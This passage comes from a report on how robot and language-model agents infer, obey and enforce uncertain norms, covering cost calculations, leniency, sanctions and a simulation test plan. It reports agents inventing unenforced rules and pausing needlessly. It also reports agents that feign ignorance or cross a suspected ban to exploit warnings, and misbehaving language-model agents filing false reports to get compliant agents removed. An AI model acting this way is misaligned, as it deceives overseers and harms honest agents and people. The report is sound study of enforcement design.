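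More importantly, the two studies measure different things. An agent that followed the norm and finished in time, but paused after every move for no reason, would count as a success in NormGym and as over-imitating in the debate study. NormGym also gave the newcomer little opportunity to copy one habit, a shared exit door, because its instructions already named the door it had to use. The test therefore shows that irrelevant habits seldom stopped GPT-5.6 Sol from following a norm it could already learn, but not that the model ignored those habits.

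The two studies' findings differ less than they first appear to, because the invented rules in Opus 5's guesses indicate that strong models also add requirements that nobody enforces. Running the same model in both settings and counting both violations and unnecessary copying would show how much of the remaining difference comes from the model and how much from the task.

The consequences depend on the setting. A robot that pauses needlessly at every corner is slow but safe, while one that copies robot 12's shortcut through the loading bay just because robot 12 is nearby endangers people.

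### Newer models and untested conditions

Models released since these experiments may do better. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, a successor to GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which an agent must work out the hidden rules of unfamiliar environments by acting in them. So the best models can now discover arbitrary rules from their own experience, the source NormGym's agents used most. ARC-AGI-3 has no other agents and no sanctions, so a high score does not show whether a model has become better at learning from what happens to others.

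Both studies also gave the newcomer unusually clear evidence. In NormGym, every violation brought an immediate and public penalty. In the debate study, only the newcomer received refusals, but it got one after every message that broke the norm. If penalties were sometimes missed, mistaken or private, as described earlier, a newcomer would have to weigh the evidence instead of looking for a single counterexample.

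Each community also had only one newcomer, surrounded by agents that already knew the norm. In the Bayesian experiments described earlier, learners invented norms and then taught them to one another when they had no experienced agent to watch. Language-model newcomers that copy habits as readily as those in the debate study might do the same if many new robots joined at once.

Finally, the norm never changed while the newcomer was learning. An agent whose guess has stopped improving by step 50 may be slow to notice when the operator switches the traffic rule at step 100. If it learns mainly from its own penalties, it might not notice the change until it has a head-on collision.

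## Acting and enforcing while the norms are uncertain

After watching ten trips without a crossing, robot 21 estimates a 57% probability that crossing the loading bay is banned. It has a load to deliver, and the shortest route runs through the bay. It can comply with the suspected ban, ignore it, or ask before deciding.

### Comply, ignore or ask

In this illustrative case, the detour around the bay costs 3 units. If there is a ban, the monitor detects 80% of crossings, and each detected crossing carries a penalty of 10 units. Asking the registry costs 1 unit, and the answer is always correct.

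| Choice | Calculation | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Always detour | 3 | 3 |
| Ignore the suspected ban | 0.57 × 0.8 × 10 | 4.56 |
| Ask, then detour only if there is a ban | 1 + 0.57 × 3 | 2.71 |

Asking is cheapest because the robot pays for the detour only when it has to. Changing one figure at a time can reverse the order:

- If the probability of a ban is below 20%, ignoring it is cheapest. Above 67%, detouring without asking is.
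- If a question costs more than 1.29 units, the robot should simply detour.
- If the monitor detects only 40% of crossings, ignoring the ban costs 2.28 and becomes the cheapest choice. Below 30%, even a robot that was certain of the ban would save by crossing, so the answer would not affect its decision.
- If the robot asks a peer that is wrong 20% of the time, asking costs 3.54 on average, which is more than the detour. Asking beats detouring only if fewer than 7% of answers are wrong.

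The robot can also use one answer for many trips. Over ten trips, asking once has an expected loss of 1 + 10 × 0.57 × 3 = 18.1 units, compared with 30 for always detouring. Crossing until it receives a penalty and detouring after that has an expected loss of about 20.7. That is not much more than asking, but it means driving through a bay that is probably closed.

Some agents already make part of this comparison. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (Yan, Nardin and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier work by Fagundes and colleagues in which agents weigh the benefit of a violation against the resulting loss and the chance of detection. The learner built by Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan ignores these losses, and with its 95% threshold robot 21 would go through the bay. A robot that could not ask should detour whenever the probability exceeded 37.5%, the point at which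 the expected penalty equals the loss from the detour. The right threshold depends on these losses, so a single threshold will be wrong for many norms.

### When the penalty understates the harm

The calculation counts only robot 21's losses, but the people unloading trucks stand to lose much more. The penalty may not reflect that, since the operator may have kept it low to avoid taking too many robots out of service. A robot that minimised its own losses would also treat a poorly monitored ban as permission.

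The designer can correct for this by including the expected harm to others in the calculation. If each forbidden crossing does 100 units of harm on average, the expected loss from ignoring the suspected ban is 0.57 × 108, or about 62 units. Robot 21 should then ask whenever the probability of a ban is above about 1%, instead of 20%. It also needs a much more reliable source, because acting on the answer is better than detouring only if fewer than 0.5% of answers are wrong.

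Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's formal model allows such a correction. For each norm the agent breaks, it subtracts a penalty multiplied by the probability that the norm exists, whether or not the violation is detected. *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (2026) similarly gives each norm a weight and selects the decision that minimises the total weight of the norms violated. In its example, a driver must move right for an emergency vehicle but must not move right if a cyclist is there. A designer can give the second norm more weight because breaking it could kill someone, even if the fines are equal.

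A robot that joins a system cannot look up the weight of a norm it has never received, but its designer can assign weights to situations instead. For example, the designer can have the robot treat any suspected norm about a place where people work as serious until it learns otherwise.

Experimenting is especially dangerous when a mistake is permanent. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that most learning algorithms with formal performance guarantees essentially rely on trying every behaviour. They prove that an agent can instead learn by asking a mentor and applying the answers to similar situations. Over time, the agent asks less often, and its average loss compared with an agent that knew the best behaviour from the start shrinks towards zero.

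The agent also needs a rule for when to ask, as *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) notes. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) gives one possible rule, in which the agent is more likely to let a mentor choose the action when it seems possible that the mentor could do much better. In the warehouse, a supervisor might remotely steer the robot past the bay. Neither asking nor handing over control helps if nobody is available to respond.

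When severe harm is possible and no reliable answer is available, robot 21 should therefore take the detour. When an agent suspects it has a duty, the cautious choice is often to perform it. If robot 21 drops a load and isn't sure whether it has to report the drop, it should send the report, because an unnecessary message does very little harm.

However, a robot that obeyed every norm it suspected would waste much of its time, because newcomers tend to infer many false ones. For some norms, there is also no cautious choice. If a robot does not know whether traffic keeps left or right, neither side is a safer guess, so it can only stay out of the aisle.

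Compliance can itself cause harm, for example if a robot waits at a closed gate while blocking a fire exit. *PAVE* (2026) has language-model agents judge whether to break a rule by asking whether compliance would cause real harm, whether the violation is the smallest that would prevent that harm, and whether a lawful alternative exists. In its examples, immediate danger from a fire justifies crossing at a red light, but being in a hurry doesn't. A robot should be allowed to make such exceptions only for dangers it can recognise reliably, because otherwise it may treat being late as an emergency.

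### Strict liability and leniency

The operator also must act under uncertainty, because it sees robot 21 leave the bay but cannot see whether the robot knew about the ban. Under strict liability, it imposes the full penalty on every violator. This needs no investigation and gives every owner a reason to check the rules. But it takes honest newcomers out of service, and the threat cannot deter a robot that does not know the norm exists.

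*Optimal Warning Strategies* (Mungan, 2013) models when an enforcer should warn first offenders instead of punishing them. Some people in the model don't know that an act is illegal. Punishing them does social harm, because people who feel unfairly treated lose trust in the authorities. Warnings avoid that harm but weaken the deterrent for people who know the law and can count on their first offence going unpunished.

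In this model, the enforcer should warn every first offender if the act does little harm and many people are uninformed. If the harm is high enough, it should warn nobody. In between, it should warn some first offenders and fine the rest. The need for warnings also falls as a law gets older and more people know it. An operator could therefore warn robots freely just after a rule changes and less often later.

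Repeat offenders know the law, so Mungan finds that their fine should equal the harm divided by the chance of detection. For a violation that does 8 units of harm and has an 80% chance of detection, the fine is 10, the penalty in robot 21's calculation. For one that does 100 units of harm with the same chance of detection, the fine is 125.

One form of leniency is a grace period, during which the operator records violations of a new norm but does not penalise them. The period should start when the norm takes effect and last at least as long as the slowest robot needs to refresh its rules. Robot 12 could exploit it by continuing to use the bay, so a grace period suits a change in report format better than a ban that protects people.

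A warning should name the broken norm, its version and the act that broke it. Robot 21 lost 50 steps of service without learning why, whereas Mungan assumes that anyone who receives a warning or a fine learns the law from it. Andrighetto, Brandts and colleagues (2013) found in *Punish and Voice* that people in laboratory experiments cooperated more, and more stably, when punishment was combined with statements of the norm than when either was used alone, and at a lower cost to the group.

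*Norm Enforcement with a Soft Touch* (Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh, 2024) compared penalties with messages in a simulated pandemic with 100 agents. A norm barred infected agents from public places. In one society, agents responded to 38% of relevant behaviour with forced quarantine. In another, they used quarantine for 20% and messages stating the norm and the possible punishment for 18%. Although messages replaced almost half of the penalties in the second society, infected agents stayed at home 95% of the time, compared with 96% in the first, and agents in both met their goals equally well. But the simulation assumed that every message was honest and that every agent understood it, and it doesn't show how messages would work without penalties behind them.

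Graded penalties start low and rise with repeated violations. Robot 21 might receive a warning for its first crossing, 10 steps out of service for its second and 50 for its third. This limits the damage from one wrong penalty, but violations have to be recorded under the owner because a robot can return under a new name.

Temporary regimentation, such as the gates that stay closed until a newcomer passes the admission test, avoids the need to penalise early mistakes. But the operator can't see what the newcomer would have done if the gates were open, so the operator should log every attempt to pass them. A robot that keeps trying to enter the bay is not ready to have the gate opened.

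### Leniency that rewards ignorance

If the first crossing brings only a warning, a robot can check for a ban by crossing. Robot 21 pays 1 unit to consult the registry but nothing to drive into the bay and wait for a warning. Its owner may even prefer that it not consult the registry, because a robot that has read the ban can no longer use ignorance as an excuse.

*An Economic Analysis of Criminal Intent and Willful Blindness* (Parameswaran, 2021, preliminary draft) models this incentive. In the model, a person takes an action if the benefit exceeds the expected penalty, which is the probability that the action is harmful times the perceived chance of detection times the fine. If the law punishes only people who were sufficiently aware of the risk, those just below the required awareness have no reason to find out more, because new information could only make them liable.

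Strict liability does not fully solve this problem in the model. People who think detection is very unlikely act without bothering to learn, while others become too cautious. Parameswaran proposes treating people who chose not to look as if they had looked and received the bad news. Under this rule, nearly everyone seeks information when it is worthwhile. However, the model concerns ignorance of facts, such as whose umbrella is on the stand. It assumes that people know the law and that a court can see exactly what a defendant believed.

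The operator can apply the same idea to norms. If the registry was working and robot 21 had time to consult it, the operator treats the robot as if it had read the ban. Ignorance is still an excuse if the registry was down, the announcement never arrived or the norm existed only as an unwritten convention.

An agent can feign ignorance of a norm, so the operator needs evidence to check its claim. Delivery receipts, registry queries and admission-test results show what a robot received. For a language-model agent, a hash of the norms in its context shows whether it still had the ban when it acted. The operator can also limit each owner to one excuse of ignorance per norm version.

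The operator could also attach a consequence to a warning by requiring the offender to reload its norms and retake the test before returning to work. For robot 21, this would have to be equivalent to a penalty of about 6 units to make crossing less attractive than asking, since 0.57 × 0.8 × 6 is 2.74, just above 2.71. That is less than the full penalty of 10, and the robot spends the time learning the rules. The requirement would not stop a robot that had no suspicion of a ban from crossing the first time, so bans that protect people still need a gate.

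### Responding to different kinds of violation

Slavkovik and colleagues distinguish unintentional violations from four kinds of deliberate disobedience and propose a different response to each. The warehouse examples in the table are illustrative.

| Kind of violation | Warehouse example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Unintentional | Robot 21 never received the ban | A milder response and better information |
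| Direct disobedience | Robot 12 uses the shortcut to save time | A sanction and a review of the monitoring |
| Justified exception | A robot enters the bay to bring first-aid supplies | No sanction, or a reduced one |
| Civil disobedience | An owner openly sends a robot through the empty bay to protest against the ban and accepts the penalty | A sanction and a record for those who review the norms |
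| Trolling | An owner repeatedly sends a robot through the bay to show that the fines don't matter | A sanction and no influence on reform of the norm |

The operator first establishes which norms applied and which of them the agent broke. It then checks whether the agent's stated reason is relevant, fits the rest of the agent's account and is consistent with reliable evidence. If the reason fails this check, the operator treats the violation as direct disobedience.

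This puts honest agents at risk when evidence is missing. Robot 21 may be unable to prove that an announcement never arrived, and a simple robot may be unable to give reasons at all. The operator should therefore check its own delivery logs before expecting an excuse from the robot.

The design keeps the norms separate from the policy on sanctions. When the operator waives a penalty, the violation stays on record, and if new evidence changes the classification, the operator records that too. If the records show that the operator accepted ignorance as an excuse from six robots in one week, there is probably a problem with its announcements. Slavkovik and colleagues did not test the design experimentally. They also assume that the institution makes no mistakes, and leave appeals to future work.

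### Sanctions decided by agents

In a large system, a central operator may not be able to judge every violation, so Yan and colleagues let the agents decide. Their programming language keeps sanction rules separate from norms, so the same violation can have different consequences depending on the circumstances. In one example, Alice has three seconds to complete a task. If she fails and is not in an emergency, another agent, Bob, must fine her within two seconds. If he doesn't, a further rule removes him from the system. A warehouse could add a similar condition that turns a newcomer's first penalty into a warning.

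Yan and colleagues applied the language to a laboratory plant that fills bottles with yogurt and other liquids. When a valve's record falls below a threshold, the agent that runs the filling station tells the valve to adjust its estimate of the flow rate. After three violations in a row, it tells the valve to clean itself. After five, the plant can stop sending orders to that station and call for manual repair. The sanctions correct likely causes first and limit the damage later. Yan and colleagues have not yet evaluated the approach in the real plant.

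Agents may also misuse the power to punish. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) put language-model agents into three simulated settings where they competed for rewards and could report one another. The researchers had trained or prompted half of the agents to misbehave, and some of these filed false reports against competitors. When every report led to immediate removal, the agents trained to misbehave got compliant agents removed nearly as fast as violators in two of the three settings.

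Removing anyone whose report failed a check discouraged abuse but punished an honest mistake as harshly as a deliberate lie. A better method gave each agent a reliability score:

reliability = (2 + v) / (3 + v + k × (1 + 2 + … + f))

Here v is the number of valid reports, f the number of false ones, and k a penalty factor. A new agent starts at 2/3. With k = 3, its first false report lowers the score to 1/3, and its second lowers it to 1/6. After one mistake, three valid reports bring the score back to 5/9. Reports from agents with low scores count for less, so an unreliable reporter loses influence but stays in the system.

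This method ranked first or second in 11 of 12 tests. The harsher rule came first in several tests with heavy abuse, but in one test it did worse than chance. All the agents had the norms in their prompts, so the study did not test enforcement against agents that lacked them. The same kind of score could still help when a reporter's norms are out of date. A robot that reports others for keeping left after the switch would soon lose influence, and the operator would learn from its false reports that the robot needs the new rule.

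*Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation* (Alam and Rai, 2025) reports experiments in which paying third parties to punish led the people they punished to contribute less to others. Alam and Rai argue that such payments make punishment a weaker signal of the norm. The operator should therefore avoid paying robots for each penalty they impose. The token scheme described earlier, in which monitors can earn tokens by finding violations, would also need a separate check of each finding.

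### A test that breaks one assumption at a time

An assessor can test a system in a simulator before it operates among people. Each of the following runs includes one known change, so the assessor can trace a failure to its cause.

1. Set two reference points. Run the system once with robots that have every norm in their records and once with robots that have none.
2. Change a norm. Switch traffic from right to left, but update every record at the same step. Any failures then come from the change itself, such as robots caught halfway down an aisle.
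3. Drop messages. Repeat the switch, lose 10% of transmissions and keep one robot out of range for 40 steps. Compare this run with the second, because without a change there would be no announcement to lose.
4. Replace agents. Keep the norms fixed and replace one of the 20 robots in each period, using newcomers from several manufacturers.
5. Hide a norm. Delete the loading-bay ban from four robots' records and see whether they recover it.
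6. Combine the disturbances. Switching each of the four on or off gives 16 combinations, few enough to run them all several times.

The assessor then takes five measurements for each run:

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Missing norms | Norms in N(t) but not in K_i(t), averaged over agents and steps |
| Stale norms | Norms in K_i(t) that were once in force but are no longer in N(t) |
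| Time to recovery | Steps from a change, an arrival or a deletion until the agent has no missing or stale norms |
| Violations | Share of opportunities to break a norm in which an agent broke it |
| Task success | Share of deliveries completed on time |

The assessor should report separately how many agents never recovered. If 15 robots recover in 10 steps and the other five never do, an average recovery time of 10 steps leaves out a quarter of the fleet.

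An agent that infers norms may have K_i(t) only as a written guess. Li and colleagues had a language model judge whether such guesses matched the true norm. Thirty people reviewed 300 of its judgments, and their median agreement was 4 out of 5. An assessor could also check whether the agent's choices fit its written guess.

To compare systems, the assessor can place each result between the two reference points:

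share recovered = (result − told none) / (told every norm − told none)

If robots complete 90% of deliveries without a violation when they know every norm and 10% when they know none, a system that reaches 50% has achieved half of the possible gain from knowing them. In NormGym, the planner with no knowledge of the norm scored 0%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 90.7% with the norm in its prompt and 44.0% when it had to infer the norm, so it achieved about 49% of the possible gain by inference.

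*NormAct* (2026) adds a general reminder about norms as a condition between no mention of them and explicit guidance. It tested three planning programs in the same scenarios under all three conditions, with 1,650 trials in each. If a reminder alone restores compliance, the agent probably had the norm but failed to apply it. If only explicit guidance works, the agent either lacked the norm or couldn't connect it to the scene.

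The pattern of results then points to a likely fault:

| Result | Likely fault |
|---|---|
| Robots with every norm still break them | The norms conflict, the robots cannot carry them out, or the sanctions are too weak |
| Robots with no norms do as well as those with all of them | The test seldom gives them a reason to break a norm |
| Failures appear when a norm changes, even with perfect delivery | The changeover plan is faulty, or open duties were not handled |
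| Failures appear only when messages are lost | Resending, version checks or regular refreshes are inadequate |
| Robots learn new norms but keep repealed ones | The update adds norms without removing those they replace |
| Newcomers cause most of the violations | The admission procedure is failing |
| Robots never recover the hidden norm | They do not detect gaps, or have no working way to look up, ask about or infer norms |
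| Violations and task success are both low | The robots are too cautious or have inferred norms that don't exist |

The combined runs can reveal faults that don't appear in the separate ones. For example, turnover alone might produce violations in 3% of opportunities and a norm change alone in 4%, while both together produce 25%. Newcomers are then probably learning the old rule from robots that missed the change. If so, giving newcomers only the current signed text should lower the combined rate.

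Rare violations require long tests. If no robot enters the bay on 100 trips that give it a reason to, the true violation rate could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 such trips without a violation.

The enforcement system needs its own test, which can include robots that lack a norm, robots that know it but claim not to, and robots that file false reports. Ye and Steinhardt measured the share of violators and the share of compliant agents that each method removed. An assessor should also measure the share of honest newcomers that received the full penalty and the share of false excuses that succeeded. If both are high, making the policy stricter or more lenient would reduce one error but increase the other, so the operator needs better evidence of which norms each robot has received.
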